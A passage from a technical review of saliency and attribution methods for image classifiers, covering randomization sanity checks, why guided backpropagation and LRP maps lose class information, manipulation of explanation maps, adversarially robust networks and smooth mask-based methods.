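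In a one-dimensional example, a row of pixels has brightness 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, continuing unchanged at both ends, and a filter's response at position $i$ is $3x_{i+1}+x_i-2x_{i-1}$. The responses are positive everywhere except at the fourth and fifth pixels, where they are −2 and −6. If negative responses are set to zero and the rest are summed, the gradient of the sum with respect to each pixel is 2, 2, 4, 3, −2, −1, 2, 2. The gradient is flat except around the step in brightness, even though the filter's weights were chosen arbitrarily, without any training.

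If the row runs the other way, from dark to bright, all the responses stay positive and the gradient is 2 throughout. An edge therefore shows up only when it flips the sign of a response, so the gradient misses some edges. A network with many different filters would detect more. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked layers. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), they made the related conjecture that low-level features dominate the maps and that the network's architecture strongly shapes those features before any training.

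The raw gradient highlights edges in this toy network, yet it passed the test on Inception v3. The results differ because the toy network adds its responses, so they all count positively, while an ordinary network gives some responses positive weights and others negative weights in the class score. This difference also explains the behavior of guided backpropagation.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

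Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, asked why guided backpropagation produces crisp maps that hardly vary with the class. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals, an extra step that Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU.

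They analysed a network with random weights and one layer of $N$ filters. Take a small patch $y$ of the photograph. Leaving out a scaling factor, the signal that arrives back at the patch is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0],$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter, $V_i$ is the weight that connects its response to the class score, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responded and 0 otherwise. The filters that respond to the patch are those that point broadly in its direction. Their components in other directions cancel when one averages many of them, and what remains is a multiple of $y$. The average of the active random filters is therefore a copy of the patch.

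For the ordinary gradient, $h(V_i)=V_i$. Half of these weights are positive and half are negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, so the copies add up, and the map approximates the photograph once every patch is back in its place. The class affects the map only through the $V_i$, and the positive weights of any class produce nearly the same average, so every class gets nearly the same map. In the one-layer network of Adebayo and colleagues, every $V_i$ equals 1, so the backward ReLU removes nothing, and the raw gradient and guided backpropagation give the same map.

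The recovery works well because a convolutional filter covers few pixels. For colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. When every unit was connected to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Deconvolution behaves the same way if the network contains max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest response in each small window.

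Training does change these maps. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, and in a trained one it dropped much of the background. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later ones random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more background disappeared. By the start of the fifth and last convolutional block, the map was almost final, and loading trained weights into the dense layers that produce the class scores made little difference. This is milder than the finding of Adebayo and colleagues, who saw no change at any stage in any of their networks. On Nie's account, the map carries information about which patches get through the network's convolutional layers, but not about the class.

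Nie and colleagues changed a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map still showed the panda, almost unchanged. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the distance between the two maps was much larger for raw gradients than for guided backpropagation. This second comparison makes raw gradients look somewhat better than they are, since two noisy maps will be far apart even if neither contains useful information about its class.

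### Rules that lose the class on the way down

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses no backward ReLU, but several of its variants have a similar problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested a wide range of methods that change the backward rules, using 200 ImageNet photographs for each result. Every method except DeepLIFT produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

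Their explanation begins with a rule that passes down only positive contributions. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to how much each pushed it up. For a whole layer this amounts to multiplying by a matrix $Z^+$ with no negative entries, so the final map is

$$r = Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,v_k,$$

where $v_k$ picks out class $k$. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$. The vector $c$ fixes the pattern of the map. The class can change only its overall scale or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes the scale.

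Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% across. If all the relevance starts on the "cat" unit, (1, 0), it becomes (0.52, 0.48) after two layers and about (0.501, 0.499) after four. If it all starts on the "dog" unit, (0, 1), it becomes (0.48, 0.52) after two layers and about (0.499, 0.501) after four. Every mixing step without negative numbers brings the two results closer, and no later step can separate them again.

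Real convolutional layers mix more slowly than this because each unit is connected only to its neighbourhood, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect directly. They injected random relevance at a chosen layer, propagated it down to the pixels and checked how similar the results became. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every method with changed rules moved towards a single pattern except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. This makes a good case that keeping positive and negative relevance separate causes the convergence.

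The finding does not apply to every LRP rule. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative, and in many ReLU networks is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. It avoids the convergence, but the photograph itself becomes visible in the map, as described above. Intermediate rules give positive contributions more weight than negative ones. Their most common setting still converged, and settings extreme enough to prevent convergence gave rather noisy maps. Sixt and colleagues mention that other researchers had used the positive-only rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A map from that rule could show which tissue activates the network's early layers, but linking that tissue to the diagnosis would take other evidence.

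### Confounding by the task

These studies seemed to rule out guided backpropagation as an explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tests showed less than they seemed to. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because it determines the label. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, so their similarity would not be evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object that matches the label, may have the same problem.

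In causal terms, the task influences both the network and the pictures, and so it confounds the comparison between a trained network and a random one. The standard correction is to compare them within each task and average over the tasks $t$ from which the picture could have come:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for picture $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test used only ordinary tasks.

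Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of what is visible. In one, they removed the bottom half of half the MNIST digits, and the network had to classify each digit as whole or cut. In another, a digit could appear beside a rectangle or an empty circle, and one network was trained to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. A third task joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. In all three tasks, raw gradients and guided backpropagation both gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the trained network's maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

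This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. It fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network trained to disregard baboons may learn convolutional layers that filter them out. It does not show that the method is reliable in ordinary use, because the formula averages over tasks, and a method can pass because of one artificial task even if its map never changes on the natural one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that on standard MNIST the difference for guided backpropagation is about zero. They also compared example maps by eye, but between networks rather than between classes in one network, so their results do not contradict the observation that the maps for "panda" and "busby" look the same.

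They conclude that if both methods pass once the tasks are better chosen, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the methods.

### What top-down scrambling leaves in place

The second major critique has a different target, namely the use of similarity scores to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared randomization tests with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the occlusion test they replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly when the researchers scrambled the network, and clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred the photograph. (Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in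 the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.)

They first show that noise wins the randomization test. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method fills its maps with fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is zero on average and the similarity is close to its minimum. The method then looks perfectly sensitive to the network. Adebayo and colleagues had in fact recorded this. When they calibrated their measures on 50 photographs, the average SSIM between a gradient map and a random one was 0.0003. They wanted to know whether high values were meaningful, and the same figure shows that low values may not be. Since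 the gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, some of the raw gradient's success in the test may come from its noisiness.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers $g$ are randomized and the lower layers $\phi$ stay trained. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of still water, $g(\phi(x))$ cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map will leave the water blank before and after the scrambling. Strong activations also limit the change. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, their formula gives about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more. The regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore tend to dominate the output for almost any random $g$.

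Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, give the clearest example. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed either. The randomization test would have given a better score to a method that wrongly produced a very different map.

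The argument weakens towards the end of the cascade, where no trained layers remain. If a guided backpropagation map looks the same for a trained network and for one whose weights are all random, preserved lower layers cannot be the reason. The argument also does not apply to the comparison between two classes in one trained network, which involves no scrambling. The gap between the two kinds of test could come from a fault in either. Blurring an object's outline may lower the score of almost any classifier, which would give maps that trace outlines an advantage in the occlusion test, however they were produced. Binder and colleagues grant that the occlusion test is imperfect too, because it feeds the network odd pictures, but they point out that it is at least run on the trained network that somebody intends to use.

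They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This is compatible with the original study, which described itself as a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation.

### Repairs, and what a pass proves

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They kept the principle that a map should respond to the weights but changed the measurement. One version uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The other randomizes the whole network at once rather than layer by layer, and replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes. They report that both versions make the results more reliable.

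The second version answers Binder's first objection. A map of pure noise is as complex before the scrambling as after it, so it shows no rise in complexity and gains no credit. The same is true of an edge detector's drawing. But the measure depends on a trained network's map being fairly simple to begin with, so it again favors tidy maps. The networks that Carter and colleagues studied could classify tiny photographs from scattered dots, and a faithful map of a network that relied on such dots would be complex from the start. Scrambling the network could add little complexity, so the map would score poorly.

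Other researchers changed the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced "competition among labels", which uses the gradients of every class score to draw the map for one class and removes pixels that appear irrelevant. With this addition, gradient × input and LRP both pass the checks. This could be evidence that the class information was recoverable all along or, equally, that the checks are not very hard to pass.

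Researchers still use the test regularly. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps from a mask-based method pass it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original procedure to the maps of a newer kind of image classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, still gives guided backpropagation as the example of a sanity-check failure and attributes the failure to the altered backward rule. Theorists have not agreed on a full explanation, however. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that each existing theory explains only one behaviour, and offers a theory intended to cover them all.

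Passing the test proves that the map depends on the weights in some way, but not that it depends on them in the right way. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels accordingly. Its maps would explain nothing, but it would pass with the best possible score because any change to the weights would give a completely different map.

A failure is more informative, provided that the network's behaviour really changed and the correct map should have changed with it. If a method draws the bird just as clearly for a random network, its unfaithful maps look object-shaped about as often as its faithful ones. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so seeing the bird should hardly change a viewer's confidence that the map is faithful. If the method's maps turn to static instead, the ratio is better, but only against this one kind of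 unfaithfulness. A random network is an extreme case that nobody would put to use. The two greyhound classifiers described earlier, one relying on the dog's head and the other on the watermark, are both fully trained and give the same labels. A method can distinguish either classifier from a random network and still draw the same dog for both.

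## Changing a map's look without changing the predictions

In the randomization tests, some maps stayed the same although the predictions changed. The reverse can also happen. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) gave a short proof in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that two networks can give identical probabilities for every possible picture and still have very different gradient maps.

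### A term that cancels

Add the same function $g(x)$ to each of the class scores $S_1,\dots,S_C$. Every exponential in the softmax then gains the factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}=p_c(x).$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's pre-softmax score $S_c$ leaves the probabilities, labels and training loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient map for class $c$ from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Choosing $g(x)=v\cdot x$ adds an arbitrary pattern $v$ to every class's map.

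Take two classes, greyhound and whippet, and a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ on the dog's head and $x_2$ in the corner. Let the greyhound score be $3x_1$ and the whippet score $x_1$. The gradient maps are $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the probability of "greyhound" depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$p_{\text{greyhound}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x_1}}.$$

Adding $10x_2$ to both scores changes the maps to $(3,10)$ and $(1,10)$. Both now mark the corner most strongly, although the formula for the probability still doesn't contain $x_2$. Wang and Wang's corner pixel was a simple case of this, because it raised every digit's score equally.

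In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) did the same to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the upper left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. Grad-CAM then highlighted the upper left corner whether the target class was soccer ball, maze or dog. Further training would not correct this, because the loss does not depend on the added term. Lerma and Lucas therefore think a similar distortion could conceivably arise by accident.

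### Why ordinary gradients have any structure

If training leaves the gradient so free, it is puzzling that ordinary networks have gradient maps in which people can recognize anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores contain an implicit model of the pictures themselves. One can read $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as the probability density of picture $x$ occurring together with class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax, and if all classes are equally common,

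$$\nabla S_c(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid c).$$

On this reading, the map shows which pixel changes would make the picture more typical of its class. It could outline a greyhound because pictures in that class contain greyhounds, regardless of which features the network uses to tell greyhounds from whippets.

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty, called score matching, that brings the implicit model closer to the real pictures. Another had a penalty that pushes the implicit model away from them, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated pictures by adjusting random inputs to raise a class score, and checked how often an independent classifier recognized the class.

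| Extra penalty | Accuracy on photographs | Generated pictures recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Pushes implicit model away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks in the last two rows also had the cleanest gradient maps, and the one in the second row had the noisiest. The cleanest maps were better at finding pixels that a network could do without. Even for the ordinary network, they identified dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did. That fits the idea that gradient maps mostly describe the pictures. But the penalty on large gradients does not involve the distribution of pictures, and it still beat score matching in the table, so smoothness may account for much of the effect. The ordinary network's implicit model was also poor, since it assigned noisy pictures a higher likelihood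 than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce such a model, but they advise against using gradients of class scores to interpret a classifier.

### What the obvious reply repairs

The obvious reply is to take the gradient of the probability instead of the score:

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla S_j\Big).$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is $p_1p_2(\nabla S_1-\nabla S_2)$. In the greyhound example, this is a multiple of $(2,0)$ with or without the corner term. Lerma and Lucas confirmed that Grad-CAM maps computed from probabilities did not change when they altered VGG19.

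This fully repairs the softmax shift, but the factor $p_1p_2$ shrinks to about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then obscure gradients of the loss, which shrink in the same way. The difference $S_1-S_2$ also cancels $g$ and does not shrink, but with 1,000 classes someone has to choose which rival class to subtract.

The reply also doesn't help against changes that are merely too small to notice. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10.

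### Retraining the network

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed maps by continuing to train finished ImageNet networks. They added a penalty on the map to the usual loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of the penalty pushed the highlights to the frame of the photograph. The table gives the results of this version for Grad-CAM, with the success rate measured on 10,000 photographs the networks had not trained on.

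| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Highlights moved to the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

No version of the penalty reduced accuracy by more than 3.1 percentage points. Another version swapped the "African elephant" map with the "firetruck" map in collages that contained both. It succeeded on about 95% of collages with VGG19 and on none with DenseNet121 when it targeted LRP. Heo and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests.

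Heo and colleagues retrained a DenseNet121 to hide the pixels its map originally ranked highest, then tested whether the network had started to use different evidence, which would make the new map right. Disturbing photographs in the order of the original map degraded the old and new networks' predictions almost equally. Disturbing them in the order of the new map did less harm than a random order. The evidence had therefore stayed roughly where it was and the new map was wrong, at least for this network and this penalty.

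A map that highlights the frame would alarm most viewers, but the same technique can make a bad classifier look acceptable. Heo and colleagues trained a network to predict people's income, and race and sex scored high in its LRP map. They retrained the network until both scored low, with essentially no change in accuracy.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why this is so easy. Real data usually occupy a thin region of the space of possible inputs. Training fixes the outputs inside that region, but most components of the gradient describe how the output changes as the input leaves it. Suppose the region has $d$ dimensions and the whole space has $D$. Then for any classifier and any suitably scaled target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and whose gradient map differs from the target by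 a mean squared error of at most $d/D$.

One example is a bank that scores applicants by $0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient is 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, which reveals the discrimination. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, the bank can add taxes as a third input and add $1000\times(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Taking the gradient of the probability instead doesn't expose the discrimination, because it is proportional to the same three numbers.

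Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the real data. For the bank, this gives about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03, with or without the added term. In their experiments, the corrected maps were also significantly harder to manipulate. For photographs, however, the method requires first estimating which directions keep a picture realistic.

### Altering the photograph

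Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the input. Starting from a photograph $x$, they searched for a nearly identical $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|h(x')-h^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is any target map, $f$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They tried six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 photographs for each. The label never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Even guided backpropagation, which hardly reacts to scrambled weights, gave way.

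Their explanation is geometric. All pictures with the same class score lie on a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. ReLUs put sharp folds in the surface, so a short step across a fold can turn the perpendicular a long way. If a smooth curve replaces each ReLU, the change in the normalized gradient map between two points on the surface is at most

$$\beta\,C\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and a smaller $\beta$ means gentler bends. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing the map with $\beta$ around 1. This recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate even for an attacker who knew about the defence. SmoothGrad protected about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. It also gave Heo and colleagues more trouble: moving its highlights convincingly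 cost VGG19 about 10 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts a label as correct if it is among the network's five best guesses.

A manipulated gradient map is still correct, because the network's gradient really is different at the altered photograph. But the experiment undermines the use of that gradient as an explanation, since it is hard to believe that the network relied on evidence for a dog in one picture and evidence for a cat in its near copy. Smoothing makes the map more stable, but the map then describes a smoothed version of the network, so its faithfulness to the original network needs a separate test.

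### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist misleading changes to images by training it on examples of them. The gradient maps of these "robust" networks often outline the object clearly, without any smoothing of the display.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) gives the best evidence that the cleaner maps of robust networks can also be more faithful. In its dataset, BlockMNIST, each picture contains a handwritten digit and a square with two diagonals, stacked in random order. Only the digit determines the label. Gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of robust networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which an ordinary network's gradient also marks places where other pictures have their digits, and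 they prove that this happens in a simplified version of the task.

It is less clear how far this extends to photographs. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and robust versions of five ImageNet networks. The robust versions had better localization scores with gradient-based methods, but not with Grad-CAM or with methods that cover parts of the picture. If the robust networks relied more on the object, scores with those other methods would probably have improved too, although coarse maps could miss a small shift. The robust networks were also less accurate on normal photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, while its accuracy on pictures altered to mislead it rose from 0.35% to 36%.

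Robust networks always scored better on deletion and ordinary networks on insertion, so the two metrics did not show which networks had the more faithful maps. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.56 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one.

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the problem in *EvalAttAI* by not removing any pixels. Their test adds a faint copy of the map to the picture several times and compares how fast accuracy falls with how fast it falls with random noise instead. They applied it to an ordinary network, a network trained on noisy pictures, and a Bayesian network, which carries uncertainty about its weights through every layer. They used CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets.

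Earlier work had found that robust networks produce more plausible maps, but Nielsen and colleagues found no general improvement in faithfulness. The exception was the Bayesian network, whose raw gradients scored consistently better than those of the other two networks. They did not use adversarial training on any of the networks, so their result does not contradict the BlockMNIST findings. Their test also favours raw gradients by design, because the gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest, so the test is better evidence about networks than about which attribution method to choose.

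### Training for the map itself

Halliwell and Lecue (2020), in *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks*, include the map in the training loss. They call a map "accurate" if it covers the object, and they treat an inaccurate one as a sign that the network has learned poor weights. Yet their penalty uses only the map's average brightness, which carries no information about where the object is. As printed, the formulas also contradict their stated aim, because a stronger map raises the loss when the network is confident and correct.

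Researchers retrained part of VGG-16 and asked 29 people which map best highlighted the named object. The network retrained with Grad-CAM gave the right label and had the preferred map in 44% of the pictures, compared with 18% for the original network. Accuracy on those pictures rose from 66% to 70%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The old and new maps were 99.8% alike by the structural similarity index. None of these figures measures whether the new maps are more faithful, or whether the network relies more on the object than before.

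To test whether retraining has improved a network, one has to change the input and compare the outputs before and after retraining. In the bank example, switching an applicant from female to male, with income and taxes fixed, adds 1.8 to the score and multiplies the odds of a loan by about six, both before and after the bank adds the tax term. The bank has therefore changed only the explanation. If a retrained network's gradient no longer marks gender and switching gender no longer affects the odds, the cleaner map reflects a fairer classifier.

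## Smoothness built into mask methods

Mask methods, like the check in the bank example, change the input and compare the outputs. They hide part of a photograph, run the classifier again and search for the region whose removal lowers the classifier's score the most. The map therefore comes from experiments on the classifier itself. But a photograph has too many possible regions for any search to try them all, so designers have to decide which kinds the search should prefer, and they have usually chosen smooth ones.

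### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out the version on which many later methods build. Their mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, a pixel with the value 0 disappears behind a fill value $\mu$, and values in between mix the two:

$$[\Phi(x;m)](u)=m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,\mu.$$

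The fill can be the average colour or random noise, but Fong and Vedaldi mostly used a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They wanted the altered picture to look like something a camera might produce, and blur creates fewer sharp contrasts than a flat colour or noise.

The search then looks for the mask that minimizes

$$\lambda_1\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. The sum is the area penalty, which charges for every hidden pixel. Without it, hiding the whole photograph would be an excellent answer. Fong and Vedaldi call this the "deletion game". In the "preservation game", the search instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else disappears.

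The method finds the mask by gradient descent. It calculates how the total would change if each mask value changed slightly, adjusts all the values, and repeats this 300 times. The starting mask is the smallest disc in the centre of the photograph that removes 99% of the score when blurred. Gradient descent can settle near its starting point, so this choice may slightly favour objects in the middle.

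### Masks that work as adversarial inputs

This objective does not limit the mask's shape, so a mask with thousands of adjustable values can produce an adversarial input. An adversarial input is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier mislabel it.

Suppose a photograph has 50,000 pixels of brightness 1 and the fill value is black. In a very simple classifier, each pixel moves the class score by 0.02, upwards for half the pixels and downwards for the rest, in no particular pattern. Hiding a solid patch of 250 pixels typically changes the score by only about 0.3, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. Another mask could dim only the 25,000 pixels that raise the score, each by 1%. Nobody would notice the change, but it lowers the score by

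$$25{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.02=5,$$

which cuts the odds of the label about 150-fold if the other scores stay the same. The area penalty doesn't help, since it charges both masks for 250 pixels.

The same thing happens with real networks, which are more complex. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognizing the cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search produced swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and added sharp artefacts to the sky.

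These masks do reveal something true about the network, since applying them makes its output collapse. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts explain part of a network's behaviour, but they want to describe how it behaves on ordinary pictures. They argue that a mask with a simple, regular structure cannot exploit the network's quirks as easily. This is a sound reason to restrict the search, but the restriction excludes every ragged mask, including any that would correctly describe a network that relies on scattered evidence in ordinary photographs.

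### The price of a ragged edge

Fong and Vedaldi made three changes. They shifted the photograph at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. They also added a total variation (TV) penalty and reduced the mask to a grid of 28 by 28 values, which they enlarged to cover the photograph. The objective became

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m)\big)\Big],$$

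where $\tau$ is the random shift, $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between a mask value and its neighbours, and $\beta$ is the power to which the penalty raises them.

An invented example shows how the TV penalty can outweigh a difference in class probability. Two masks each hide four pixels away from the image border, so their area penalties are equal. One hides four pixels that do not touch each other, and the other hides a 2 by 2 block. The TV is the number of sides between a hidden pixel and a visible one, which is 16 for the scattered mask and 8 for the block. The loss is the class probability that remains after hiding the pixels, and $\lambda_2$ is 0.01, so the TV penalties are 0.16 and 0.08. The optimizer therefore favours the block unless the scattered mask leaves a class probability at least 0.08 lower.

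| Mask | Loss | TV | Loss + 0.01 × TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scattered pixels | 0.10 | 16 | 0.26 |
| One 2 by 2 block | 0.15 | 8 | 0.23 |

The method selects the block even though it explains the output less well. With a weight below 0.00625, it would select the scattered pixels instead. The map's shape therefore depends on the weight the experimenter chose, even though the classifier stays the same.

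The advantage grows with the size of the region. A block of $n$ by $n$ pixels has a TV of $4n$, and the same number of isolated pixels has a TV of $4n^2$. With a weight of 0.01, the penalties at 6 by 6 are 0.24 and 1.44. Even if the scattered mask removed the class probability completely and the block left it at 1, the block would still have the lower total, 1.24 against 1.44. At this size or larger, no classifier output could make the isolated pixels score better. The weight of 0.01 is Fong and Vedaldi's default, although their search also allows mask values between 0 and 1, which can soften the penalty.

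The penalty favours compact shapes and, with the power $\beta$ set to 3, also soft edges. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, while one that climbs in ten steps of 0.1 adds only $10\times0.1^3=0.01$.

The coarse grid is stricter than the penalty because it prevents fine detail, while the penalty only discourages it. Each of the grid's 784 values controls a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and Fong and Vedaldi also blur the enlarged mask. If a network relied on single pixels, this mask could not show it.

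They report that the method did not produce useful maps for very small objects, and they attribute this to the area and TV penalties. A classifier can rely on a small object just as much as on a large one, so the failure comes from the method.

The smooth maps still contain information about the classifier. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the score more. They also made masks for ordinary photographs and for adversarially altered copies. A second network, trained to tell the two apart from the masks alone, was right 93.6% of the time. This would not have been possible if the masks depended only on what a person sees in the photograph. So a smooth map can show roughly which area mattered, but its smoothness and compactness are not evidence that the network relied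 on something smooth or compact.

### Smoothness without a penalty

Later methods removed the TV penalty and kept the smoothness. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, does not search at all. As Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, describe it, the method covers the picture with random patterns and weights each pattern by its effect on the output. Apart from scaling, the map is

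$$h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot M_i)\,M_i,$$

where each $M_i$ is a coarse random mask enlarged to the size of the photograph. An average of smooth masks is smooth whatever the weights are. If the classifier returned random numbers, the map would be almost flat, and rescaling it for display would bring out soft blobs.

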